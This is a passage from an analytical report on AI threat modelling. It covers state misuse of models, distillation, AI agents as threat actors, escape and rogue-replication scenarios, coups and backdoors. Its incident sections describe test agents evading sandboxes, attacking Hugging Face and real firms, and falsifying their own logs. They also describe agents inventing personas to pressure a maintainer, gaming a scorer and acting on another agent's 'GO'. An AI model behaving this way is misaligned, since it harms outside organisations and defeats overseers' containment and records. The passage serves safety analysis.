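- The toxin researcher asked Claude to keep the substances' identities vague in progress reports, which could suggest a secret weapon or just ordinary government secrecy.

Several such signs together may justify an investigation, but they don't allow an analyst to estimate the probability of harmful intent with much confidence. Anthropic's answer is to give only verified scientists and institutions access to the most advanced biological abilities. This seems better than relying on filters alone, but a company can verify who a scientist is more easily than what a government plans to do with the results.

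### Do experts really gain less?

The assumption that experts gain little from AI is now harder to defend. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams developing new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success. The company placed the model below CB-2, its threshold for replacing the rare experts such work requires, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

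The strongest evidence came from a harmless exercise on protecting rice from an engineered crop disease. Six biologists, three of them plant disease specialists and three generalists, each worked with an AI specialist and Mythos 5 for 16 hours. Two of the three pairs with a generalist did better than all three pairs with a plant disease specialist. Expert graders estimated that similar plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

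Six pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and no group worked without AI, so the graders could only guess how much time it saved. The result is also based on written plans that nobody tested in a laboratory. Still, the result suggests that a state without world-class specialists could gain more than one that already employs them.

In Anthropic's chemistry tests, users with more expertise benefited more from the model. The model made arithmetic errors, presented invented quantities as confidently as real ones, and produced instructions that only trained chemists could carry out on a larger scale. These weaknesses would stop many novices, but a state laboratory has people who can correct the errors and carry out the instructions. An expert could gain more than a novice in absolute terms, even though the expert needs less help.

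Anthropic had been more reassuring about its February model, Claude Opus 4.6. In its risk report, Anthropic considered a "moderately resourced" programme, such as a team with expert support, that wanted to make a new weapon. It concluded that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced actors do this, and called the risk low but very uncertain. In one trial, experts with doctorates used the model to plan how to reconstruct a difficult virus. Their plans averaged 5.6 critical failures, well above the 1.8 that Anthropic considered enough to rule out serious concern on that test.

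This is compatible with Anthropic's statement from the same month, reported by Zhang, that it could not confidently rule out help to such programmes when states run them. The company thought the help was probably small, but it had no test that could settle the question and had not yet worked out in detail where such a programme would benefit most. Anthropic later said that it also didn't know how much Sonnet 5 might speed up weapons work by people with existing expertise.

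### Stolen, copied and home-grown models

A state that steals a model's weights avoids most of the safeguards on public access, because it can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring, as anyone can with an open-weight model. It can also train away any remaining refusals. Anthropic thinks further training might restore dangerous knowledge removed from the training data.

Anthropic's risk report says most attackers would find it difficult to steal its protected models, but it excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that claim. In June, the company wrote that a highly capable state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, but that it didn't think such states were prioritising this. Outsiders can't easily check either judgement, because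 the details of companies' defences and governments' intentions are secret.

A state that steals a model also needs enough chips and engineers to run it, and would not automatically receive later versions. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about six months, as Casper estimates, one theft would give the state only a temporary lead. But six months could be valuable during a war or a weapons programme, and the state could attempt another theft.

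A developer can also imitate a model without stealing its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic's September report says that seven laboratories based in China did this to Claude without permission. Anthropic attributes the largest campaign to Alibaba and observed more than 151 million exchanges from it between May and July 2026. The copies don't inherit Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic says they can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied answers contain little about those subjects.

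These laboratories' governments could use the resulting models, although the laboratories are companies rather than weapons programmes and Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its products. A state can also train its own model or download an open-weight one. A Chinese military researcher described in the September report ran a private model alongside Claude while building software to plan attacks on air defences, and he changed the software's default targets to sites in Taiwan.

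### Should misuse thresholds cover states?

The Frontier Model Forum found that developers' cyber policies generally set no thresholds for AI help to highly skilled, well-resourced hackers. It suggests that these actors may get less immediate value from AI and may pay more attention to international norms, but accepts that they could also do the greatest harm. Another reason to leave out the leading powers is that they have access to their own models.

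The June findings weaken the argument from low uplift. The argument from norms and deterrence is stronger for open attacks on other countries than for espionage or secret weapons research, where a state expects to avoid blame. Anthropic's risk report says there is credible evidence that secret biological or chemical weapons programmes exist, citing a US government assessment. If that is right, the international ban on these weapons has not restrained every state.

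The argument that states can use their own models is strong for China and the United States but much weaker for countries without a leading AI company. Such a country could use an open-weight model, but it would still gain from a better closed one. Moderately resourced states are therefore the best candidates for a separate misuse threshold, because they may have enough laboratories and trained staff to use expert advice but too few specialists to do without it.

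Stricter refusals would achieve less against the leading powers, but a developer still needs to include these states in its threat model when deciding how to protect model weights. The risk report recommends security at roughly RAND's fourth level for models that could significantly help programmes make new and far more destructive weapons.

Some critics think biology gets too much attention compared with other state uses of AI. In The Irish Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute comments on the debate over AI and human extinction, arguing that AI for hacking and warfare could be far more deadly. The September cases give some support to looking beyond biology, since they also include missile guidance, drone swarms and air-defence targeting.

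Companies also have to decide which states count as threats. According to Anthropic's risk report, the company is willing to provide its models without the usual biological and chemical filters to any appropriately authorised user on American secret government networks, if it has the capacity. It relies on the government's vetting to keep out individuals who might misuse the models. Such vetting does little to address the risk that a government itself might authorise a harmful use, which a threat model for states is supposed to cover.

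## When is an AI agent itself the threat actor?

An AI agent is the threat actor when harm results from a course of action that the agent chose and no human intended. Claude did most of the hands-on work in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, but people picked the targets and wanted the data, so Claude was the hackers' tool. Suppose instead that a company asks an agent to repair a slow database, and the agent breaks into a supplier's network because it expects to find the solution there. The agent is then the threat actor, since nobody at the company intended a break-in.

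Ordinary software faults also cause unintended harm. But a faulty program usually stops or repeats itself when it meets an obstacle, whereas an agent whose route is blocked may look for another. A network filter that contains the program might only delay the agent, so it makes sense to treat the agent as an adversary when planning defences.

An agent can be a threat actor without malice or consciousness. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* traces a simple motive to training, in which developers reward models for convincing them that a problem is solved. An agent trained like this may cheat, hide the cheating or take extra computing power because each helps it finish. Investigators often write that an agent "believed" or "wanted" something. They mean that its written reasoning or behaviour fits that description, which is enough for threat modelling.

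### How the usual questions change

An analyst can assume that a novice intends harm, but has to assess an AI agent's capability and propensity separately. A model might be able to break into a hospital's network but never try, or it might try often and always fail. To test capability, evaluators tell the agent to carry out an attack in a simulation and see whether it succeeds. To test propensity, they give it a legitimate task, leave a harmful route open and see whether it takes that route.

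The two combine in a simple formula:

> Expected incidents = number of runs × chance that the agent tries × chance that it succeeds

A rare propensity for harmful behaviour is easy to miss in testing and can still matter a lot once many people use the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents complete a million tasks a year, try something harmful in 1 of every 10,000, and succeed in a fifth of those attempts. The company should expect 20 incidents a year. But if it had tested the agent on 1,000 tasks before release, it would have had about a 90% chance of seeing no attempts.

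Copies of a model can also act together, and they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a bank requires two employees to approve every large payment, and each has a 1% chance of approving a fraudulent one. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve it 1 time in 10,000. If two copies of a model with the same 1% error rate do the checking, whatever fools the first will probably fool the second, so the chance could be close to 1 in 100.

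A gang that extorts money from hospitals first has to break into the network. An agent that a hospital uses to manage its computers already has network access and working passwords, so it can skip this first step of the attack chain.

The agent may also be impossible to deter. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) warn that defence planners would overlook a powerful rogue AI because they focus on states and other human adversaries. Their evidence came mostly from experiments on deception, persuasion and self-replication, but within a year there were real incidents to study.

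### Three loss-of-control scenarios

In the mildest scenario, an agent exceeds its authority while pursuing an assigned task. It meets an obstacle, gets around it in a way its operator did not approve, and harms an outsider in the process. The main constraint on such harm is usually containment, meaning the barriers between the agent and everything it isn't supposed to touch. The damage may be serious, but the agent has no obvious reason to continue after it finishes the task or its run ends.

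The second scenario is an agent that undermines its developer's work. AI companies use agents to write code, run experiments and monitor other agents. Such an agent could falsify a safety test, weaken a monitoring system or put a hidden flaw in the next model. It could also run copies of itself on the company's computers without permission, which METR calls a rogue deployment. This scenario is harder to detect than the first, because the company may be relying on the agent's own work to find problems. METR's 2026 report on rogue deployments, as quoted by 80,000 Hours, found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If the task is a piece of safety research, a convincing fake result could do as much damage as deliberate sabotage, even if the agent was only trying to pass a test.

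In the third scenario, an AI system survives outside its developer's control. METR described the best-known version in 2024 and called it "rogue replication". First, a model's weights get out through theft, a leak or the model's own actions. The model then earns or steals money, rents or hijacks computers, and starts more copies of itself, which do the same while evading attempts to shut them down. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale.

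Whether such a population grows depends on how quickly defenders find the copies. In an invented example, 1,000 copies earn enough each month to increase their number by 20%. If defenders then shut down 10% of the total every month, the population grows by 8% a month and reaches about 2,500 after a year. If they shut down 25%, it shrinks to about 280. In this scenario, cloud companies would matter as much as AI developers because they can see what is running on their machines.

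Since 2024, agents have become much better at hacking, and in 2026 some broke into real companies, collected working passwords and used a hijacked cloud machine as a base. Researchers have also focused more on what an agent could do without leaving its developer. An agent inside an AI company is already close to its own weights and to the specialised chips that a large model needs, whereas outside it would have to find and pay for those chips. An agent seeking influence might therefore do better by staying inside the company.

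### Is an agent like a human insider?

A dishonest employee is a good starting point for modelling an AI agent as a threat actor. Both have legitimate access, know how the organisation works and can do harm without breaking in. Companies already limit employees to the systems their jobs require, keep logs that employees can't edit, and require a second person's approval for sensitive steps. The first two measures work for agents with little change.

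A dishonest employee has to recruit accomplices one at a time, and any of them might report the plan. A developer can start thousands of copies of an AI model in an afternoon, and if one copy is inclined to go along with such a plan, many of the others probably are too. For the same reason, requiring a second approval works much less well if the second approver is a copy of the first.

Agents can also be worse than employees at recognising who has the authority to give them orders. An accountant who received a note from a stranger saying "go ahead" would normally check with a manager. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, during the attack on Hugging Face, an agent paused because it recognised that it should not attack an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation.

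In other ways, an agent is easier to manage than a human employee. A company can't check an agent's references, but it can put the same model through thousands of tests and read its reasoning, which no employer can do with a job applicant. It can also stop every copy at once, as long as it notices the problem and still controls the computers.

### The Hugging Face breach

The largest of the 2026 incidents began as a test in July, when OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure what the models could do without them. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. Instead, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised inside one of OpenAI's internal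 servers. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them access for six days and did not pay them for the assessment. The three researchers attribute about 95% of the agents to an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

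The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. From 13 to 19 July, after the main attack, agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

The first accounts made the motive sound simple. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July, it described the models as intensely focused on finding a solution to the test. Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI didn't know it was hacking and was just completing a task.

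Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed without attacking anyone.

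Their written reasoning also shows that agents recognised the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they expected the results to help the group. Of 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. Others refused, including one that OpenAI quotes: "Current board shows people gaining HF worker RCE, clearly unethical. We won't." "HF worker RCE" refers to the ability to run code on Hugging Face's machines.

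The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contain faked entries, all of them small tests that were easy to spot. The agents wanted to fool the scorer, and they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation. This is reassuring about their motive but less so about their ability, since a method for faking records could fool a human reader as well as a scorer.

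The investigators could not read some 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out, and they found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. They also could not question the main model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it, and OpenAI chose the dates they could examine.

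The agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reported that METR had included this question in its own list of what investigators should ask after such an incident. It is probably the most important question for a threat model, and it remains unanswered.

### Anthropic's three incidents and AISI's 122 runs

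The breach prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, according to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found six runs, the earliest from April, in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environment.

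The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and continued. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. It obtained passwords and access to several hundred rows of live data.
- Mythos 5 considered early on that its plan would be a real attack if the internet was real, then talked itself out of the idea, partly because it took the date, 2026, as proof of a staged environment. Its malicious software ran on 15 real systems.
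- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the company was real and stopped.

Anthropic points out that its newest model behaved best, which fits the hope that more advanced models respond more appropriately. But Anthropic accepts that three models in three different situations can't establish a trend. Even the newest model had broken into a company before it stopped.

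The AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a simulated network attack 122 times with seven models. It switched off the developers' hacking filters and allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

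In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's volunteer maintainer for approval. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its first alert, but it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

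Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (about 3%). The runs influenced each other, so these rates are a weak basis for comparing the models. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

AISI's rate of 10 runs in 122 (about 1 in 12) also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 6 in 141,006 (about 1 in 23,500) to show that Claude was far safer when Anthropic ran it. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and included failed attempts in its count, whereas Anthropic counted only cases in which Claude got into a real system. A propensity figure means little unless readers know what opportunity the agent had and what conduct the evaluators counted.

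The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites that summer.

### Is the next model better behaved?

OpenAI presents GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026, as much better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one OpenAI test, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, it found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour from Astra as from Sol. It also reports that Astra is significantly less likely to take destructive actions in realistic office and browsing tasks.

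AISI's tests suggest otherwise. The institute ran a pre-release version of Astra in a fully simulated environment with the hacking filters off. Astra attacked targets outside its task and completed the attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, The Next Web reported in September. Socket, a security company, notes that Astra also created fake identities in independent tests, and that OpenAI's launch announcement left these findings out.

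Astra therefore looks far better than Sol in one test and more than four times worse in another, possibly because AISI's figure counts completed attacks and so depends on capability as well as propensity. To use invented numbers, if both models attempted the attack in 30% of runs, but Sol completed a fifth of its attempts and Astra nearly all of them, the results would be about 6% and 29%, even though the models were equally inclined to try.

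The tests also put the models in different situations, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. OpenAI acknowledges that this limits what its results can show. It would help if evaluators always reported attempted and completed attacks separately. For a hospital using such an agent, however, the number of completed attacks matters most, so a more capable model must be much less likely to misbehave for the danger to stay the same.

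### Did the agents fail, or the people?

These cases can be read as agents acting against their operators' wishes, or as the result people should have expected when they built unsafe tests and switched off the safeguards. The table compares the evidence.

| | Hugging Face breach | Anthropic's incidents | AISI's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but the agents got around the block | Open by mistake, although the prompt denied it | Open on purpose |
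| What operators got wrong | Missed warnings, set impossible tasks and left the runs without suitable monitoring | Did not check the connection or watch the runs closely | Set no clear rules for internet use and had no live monitoring |
| What agents recognised | That the attack was out of scope | In some runs, that the target was real | Unclear |

There is a strong case for blaming the operators. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a board to communicate, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. In early July, agents overloaded the server they were using as a board. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed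 hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

The difficulty of the tasks also pushed the agents towards cheating. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A persistent agent that is given an impossible task and no acceptable way to give up is likely to try cheating.

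OpenAI also found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure in these tests can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the software and instructions that ordinary ChatGPT users get. This is the best evidence that the set-up was to blame, though OpenAI designed the test itself, after the incident. A large number of agents may still cause many incidents at the lower rate. If the original rate were 1 in 10 (an invented figure), a hundredfold reduction would bring it to 1 in 1,000, and 20,000 agents would still make about 20 attempts.

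But the set-up can't explain everything. Some agents saw the same message board, had the same kind of task and refused to join, so the conditions didn't force the others to attack. At AISI, misconfigured prompts led some agents to think there was no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had all the instructions they needed. Nobody had told AISI's agents how they could use the internet, but according to OpenAI, the prompt did name the networks they were allowed to attack. An employee given those instructions wouldn't need a further rule against inventing people to deceive a volunteer.

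The cases differ in how much a failure of alignment contributed. Anthropic calls its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which seems right for most of what happened, because Claude had received false information about where it was. That description fits Opus 4.7 less well, since that model continued after recognising a real company. In the Hugging Face case, the agents got through a barrier, knew they were out of bounds and carried on for days. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI itself concluded that alignment had failed as much as security.

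For a threat model, the two readings describe different causes of the same attack. The agents' propensities determined how they used the access that the operators' mistakes gave them. Either better behaviour or better containment could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Since the breach, OpenAI has said it is working on both, which is safer than relying on one.

### How close was this to losing control for good?

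None of these incidents was an irreversible loss of control. People stopped the runs, changed the passwords and, in OpenAI's case, encrypted the main model and took it out of use. Anthropic found that none of its models had copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape. The attack on Hugging Face faded on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators investigators had identified. The findings contain no evidence that the coordinators had arranged to keep operating after their runs ended.

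If the fault lay mainly with the agents, the incidents show that agents can knowingly exceed their authority, cooperate in large numbers, and try to falsify the records that people use to check on them. These are some of the things the worst scenarios require, but the incidents aren't evidence that agents have lasting goals of their own. An agent that wants only to pass a test has no reason to keep operating after the test, though it might resist interruption before it finishes. A task such as "keep this service running" never finishes, so the same behaviour could be much more dangerous in an agent with an open-ended job.

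If people were mainly at fault, the evidence bears less on what agents are inclined to do than on whether anyone would stop them in time. Agents regained internet access on 8 July, and OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced an intrusion. That same day, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI calculates that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company is testing the system on an incident it already understands, and in June its staff received an alert and let the run continue.

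Human errors are easier to correct than a model's propensities, but containment has to work every time. As a hypothetical example, if a company runs 50 large tests a year, each with a 2% chance of a serious containment mistake, it has about a 64% chance of at least one such mistake that year. Whether the company can recover depends on the agents. The agents in the July 2026 breach were trying to get a passing score, and people could still switch them off. OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot" and expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. If agents like these ran on an open-weight model, its developer could not shut them down centrally.

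## Which cases do the five kinds of actor miss?

The five categories work best when a single actor plans and carries out a whole attack. But a state may hire criminals or arm terrorists, and a person may give an agent a harmful goal and leave it running. The categories also miss harms that have no attacker, and employees of the company that made the model, some of whom are among the people best placed to misuse it.

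### Criminals and terrorists with a state behind them

In 2017, American prosecutors charged two Russian intelligence officers with using two criminal hackers to get into email accounts. The charges followed a theft of data on at least 500 million Yahoo users. The officers wanted the messages of journalists and officials. One of the hackers, who was safe in Russia, also searched the accounts for credit card and gift card numbers. The other hacker lived in Canada and went to prison.

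Threat models for criminals are based on the assumptions that an attack has to pay for itself and that the attackers fear arrest. Only the second assumption fails if a state tolerates a gang, but both can fail if the state hires it. In the earlier invented example, each attack cost the extortion gang $40,000, not counting the risk of arrest. If a government pays the gang $60,000 per attack and keeps its police away, the gang makes $20,000 per attack even if no hospital ever pays. Good backups would then still help a hospital recover, but they would no longer discourage the attack.

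State sponsorship also changes what a terrorist group can do. Cook, Klein and Molas (2024), in *Terrorist Exploitation of AI*, report that Iran supplied armed drones to three militias in Iraq in 2022, so the militias did not have to build or buy their own. They suggest that a state could also give such a group models that make up for its lack of trained staff, or use AI to pick the group's targets or hide the state's involvement.

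Analysts usually assume that terrorists can't get the materials for weapons of mass destruction. A sponsor could supply them, but it would have to trust a group it can't fully control with something that investigators might trace back to the sponsor. Supplying an AI model would be much less risky, but it would also help less, because the group would still need the materials.

### Agents let loose, and agents that hire people

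In 2023, an anonymous user told an early agent, nicknamed ChaosGPT, to destroy humanity. The agent searched the web, posted on Twitter and achieved nothing. A more capable agent with the same instructions would fit neither the lone-actor nor the autonomous-agent category.

A model of lone actors assumes that the person's skill and patience limit the attack, and that an arrest ends it. Neither assumption holds if the person tells an agent to do harm and the agent can work without them. A model of autonomous agents covers harmful behaviour that nobody asked for, but this agent is following instructions. In the earlier example, a company's agents caused 20 incidents in a million ordinary tasks. If 100 people each launched one agent that always tried to do harm, and a fifth of the agents succeeded, they would also cause 20 incidents.

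The assumption that software can't do physical work also fails if an agent can recruit people to do it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4, in a test with help from evaluators, persuaded a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight. The worker had no harmful intent, so an analyst who profiled him would have found no cause for concern.

In the same way, an agent could divide a larger job among a courier, a supplier and a contract laboratory so that none of them saw the whole plan. Trained laboratory staff would bring the tacit knowledge that a novice lacks. But the agent would need money, and each person it approached might ask questions. Suppliers and laboratories that check who their customers are would therefore be a better defence than measures aimed at the helpers' intentions.

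### Employees and company leaders

An employee of an AI company may work alone, but the usual model of a lone actor assumes someone outside the company who has to get past its safeguards. The employee may be able to use a version of the model that rarely refuses, and may know what the monitoring misses. *AI Integrity* says that foreign intelligence services can recruit such people, so one attack can combine a state's aims with an insider's access. American law may also deter such employees less than it seems. According to the report, no known case tests whether the main computer crime statute covers employees who tamper with a model through legitimate access.

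One remedy is to reduce the number of unrestricted models. In a discussion of AI-enabled coups, a commenter asked why developers need a model that only tries to be helpful. The person who replied agreed that developers could plausibly train internal models with some safeguards, remove those safeguards for particular tests, and then delete the unrestricted version.

Company leaders are harder to restrain. According to *AI Integrity*, they can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need, and influence the internal reviews that might catch them. Requiring a manager's approval does little if the manager is the threat. Better safeguards would be requiring several people to approve a change to a model and keeping logs that no executive can edit.

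### AI-enabled coups

Someone who stages a coup today needs soldiers, officials and workers to go along with it, and any of them can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check. They have in mind future systems that outperform the best human experts at things like weapons development, strategy and hacking. They see three dangers:

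- A leader could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him.
- Someone could build AI systems with a secret loyalty, so that they seem to serve everyone while working for one person. If those systems then helped to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.
- A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, develop weapons or hack into a country's military robots.

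In their view, the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, even in established democracies. These plotters may not need to control a whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when other forces did not intervene. The "state" category fits them badly because it treats a government as a single actor, whereas in a coup one part of a government or company turns against the rest.

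The main objection is that power may stay distributed. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world but accepts that AI may never become powerful enough to cause it, and that automating AI research may not give any developer a lasting lead. People who have power now, including voters and the media, will also fight to keep it. The article replies that they can resist only if they can tell what is happening, which would be difficult if development were fast and secret.

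The evidence so far favours the objection about a lead, because rival and open-weight models have usually caught up with the leaders within months. The danger from exclusive access therefore depends heavily on whether AI that improves itself lets one project get far ahead. The forum post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* argues that Anthropic's Mythos is the first model to make hacking military systems feel like a near-term threat. That seems premature, because this route also requires armed forces to have widely deployed autonomous weapons, and nobody has shown publicly that Mythos can defeat well-defended networks.

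Countermeasures can also increase other risks. More government oversight of AI companies would make a coup by an executive harder but, as 80,000 Hours points out, might make one by officials easier. Some commenters on Davidson and colleagues' summary also worry that preventing a human takeover might make an AI takeover more likely. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future and a human takeover only a tenth of it. If a measure cuts the chance of a human takeover by one percentage point but raises the chance of an AI takeover by a fifth of a point, it saves 0.1% of the future's value in expectation and loses 0.2%.

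The reply is that a plotter has to trust AI systems with enormous power and can't rely on people to check them, because most people would oppose him. If the systems then hand power to him, they were probably well aligned and unlikely to seize it for themselves. Preventing the coup would then usually mean that neither the plotter nor the AI systems take over. This argument is plausible but hard to test, so it makes sense to start with measures that help against both coups and AI takeover, such as auditing models for hidden loyalties.

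### Matching the actors to the harm

Secret loyalties are the most ambitious way to tamper with a model. A simpler one is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. A coding model might write insecure software only when it recognises a government project. An outsider can plant a backdoor by putting text where a developer will collect training data. *AI Integrity* cites research by Anthropic in which 250 documents were enough to plant one in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Creating a secret loyalty probably requires access to the private data from later stages of training, which usually only an insider has.

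The report assesses who might attempt such attacks:

| Actor | Assessment in *AI Integrity* | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| States | Most likely | Strong motives, large resources and a record of sabotage |
| Insiders | Moderately likely | Access and knowledge, but a risk of prosecution |
| Terrorist groups | Moderately likely to try, less likely to succeed | Limited to crude methods, such as poisoning public data |
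| Misaligned AI agents | Possible in the near future, with no rating | Could tamper with the training of their successors |
| Financially motivated criminals | Left out | Too little profit for the difficulty |

An analyst who reused a list of actors from a ransomware study would put criminals first and might forget employees. It is better to choose the harm first, then ask who would want it and who could carry out the step needed to cause it.

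Even a list made for a particular harm can have gaps. *AI Integrity* describes a real case, a backdoor in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, but the lone security researcher behind it, known as Pliny the Liberator, fits none of the types of actor on its list. The list also leaves out criminals. The report considers one way they might profit, by biasing a model that investors use and betting on the result, and judges it too complicated to be worth the trouble. That reasoning assumes that criminals work for themselves. If a state paid a gang to poison public data, the gang wouldn't need to make money from the attack itself.

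### Harms that nobody intends

An analyst who starts by asking who would cause a harm may overlook harms that nobody intends. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) separates accidents from systemic harms, which emerge from the actions of many people and organisations. AI could make accidents worse even if it made fewer mistakes than people, because one failure in a connected system might shut down a whole power grid.

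The risk from a race between developers is harder to see from inside any one company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten developers has a 2% chance of a serious accident each year, so the chance of at least one accident is about 18%. If competition leads all ten to cut their testing, and each one's risk rises to 4%, the chance of at least one accident rises to about 34%. Each company would see an increase of only two percentage points in its own threat model.

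People could also lose influence gradually. Governments now depend on their citizens' work and taxes, so even selfish politicians have a reason to keep people healthy and content. 80,000 Hours warns that this reason would disappear if AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax. Elections might continue without mattering much. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, said in an interview with Qureshi that a small elite could end up with extreme power without a coup. In *New 80k problem profile*, she is unsure whether it is better to intervene early, when events look like a slow erosion of checks and balances, or late, when they look like a power grab.

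Studying actors one at a time can also miss how harms combine. For example, if AI-generated disinformation had led people to distrust official announcements, a cyberattack on hospitals could do more damage because patients would ignore advice about where to go.

The usual reply is that these problems need a different tool. Engineers already study accidents by asking how each part of a system could fail and what else would fail with it. To study a race, analysts need to look at the developers' incentives and whether they could agree to slow down together. To study gradual loss of influence, they need to track indicators for years, such as the share of government revenue that comes from workers. Refusals and account bans would do little about any of these problems.

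Bales shows that a threat model doesn't need a single actor. His model instead rests on three claims to check: that AI causes several kinds of harm, that these harms make each other much worse, and that the total is catastrophic. He aims to show only that this is plausible enough to study. He assumes that no single actor comes to dominate the world and that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and he sets aside most of AI's benefits. His model therefore complements the coup scenario but doesn't establish how likely either scenario is.

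The reply is convincing only if somebody uses the other tools. A developer could list the harms that its actor-based model leaves out and name who is responsible for each, much as nuclear planners make the state responsible for threats beyond the design basis.

### A rule for mixed cases

Several actors may share an attack. For example, a state might hire an extortion gang to disable hospitals, and the gang might use an AI agent. The analyst can treat them as one attacker with their combined capacities and the weakest deterrent that applies to any of them, and should also record what each one supplies.

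| What the attack needs | Who supplies it | What might take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Money and protection from arrest | The state | Sanctions or diplomatic pressure |
| Skilled work inside the network | The AI agent | Closing the account, unless the model is open-weight |
| People to direct the agent | The gang | Arrest, if they travel abroad |

The combined profile is a cautious starting point and will often overstate the danger, because partners distrust each other and lose time when they hand over work. Judging a partnership by its least deterrable member can also mislead. If terrorists need a pathogen that only their sponsor can provide, the sponsor's fear of retaliation can prevent the attack even if the terrorists have no such fear. The analyst then has to ask whether the terrorists could get what they need another way. If an AI model can replace the sponsor, threats against the sponsor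 will no longer prevent the attack.

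## Which actors do company policies and laws plan for?

AI companies' safety policies plan mainly for novices who want a chemical or biological weapon, and for AI models that can carry out cyberattacks without human help. They contain much less about terrorist groups, criminal groups and states. The new laws on frontier AI largely let the companies choose which actors to plan for.

### What twelve developers published

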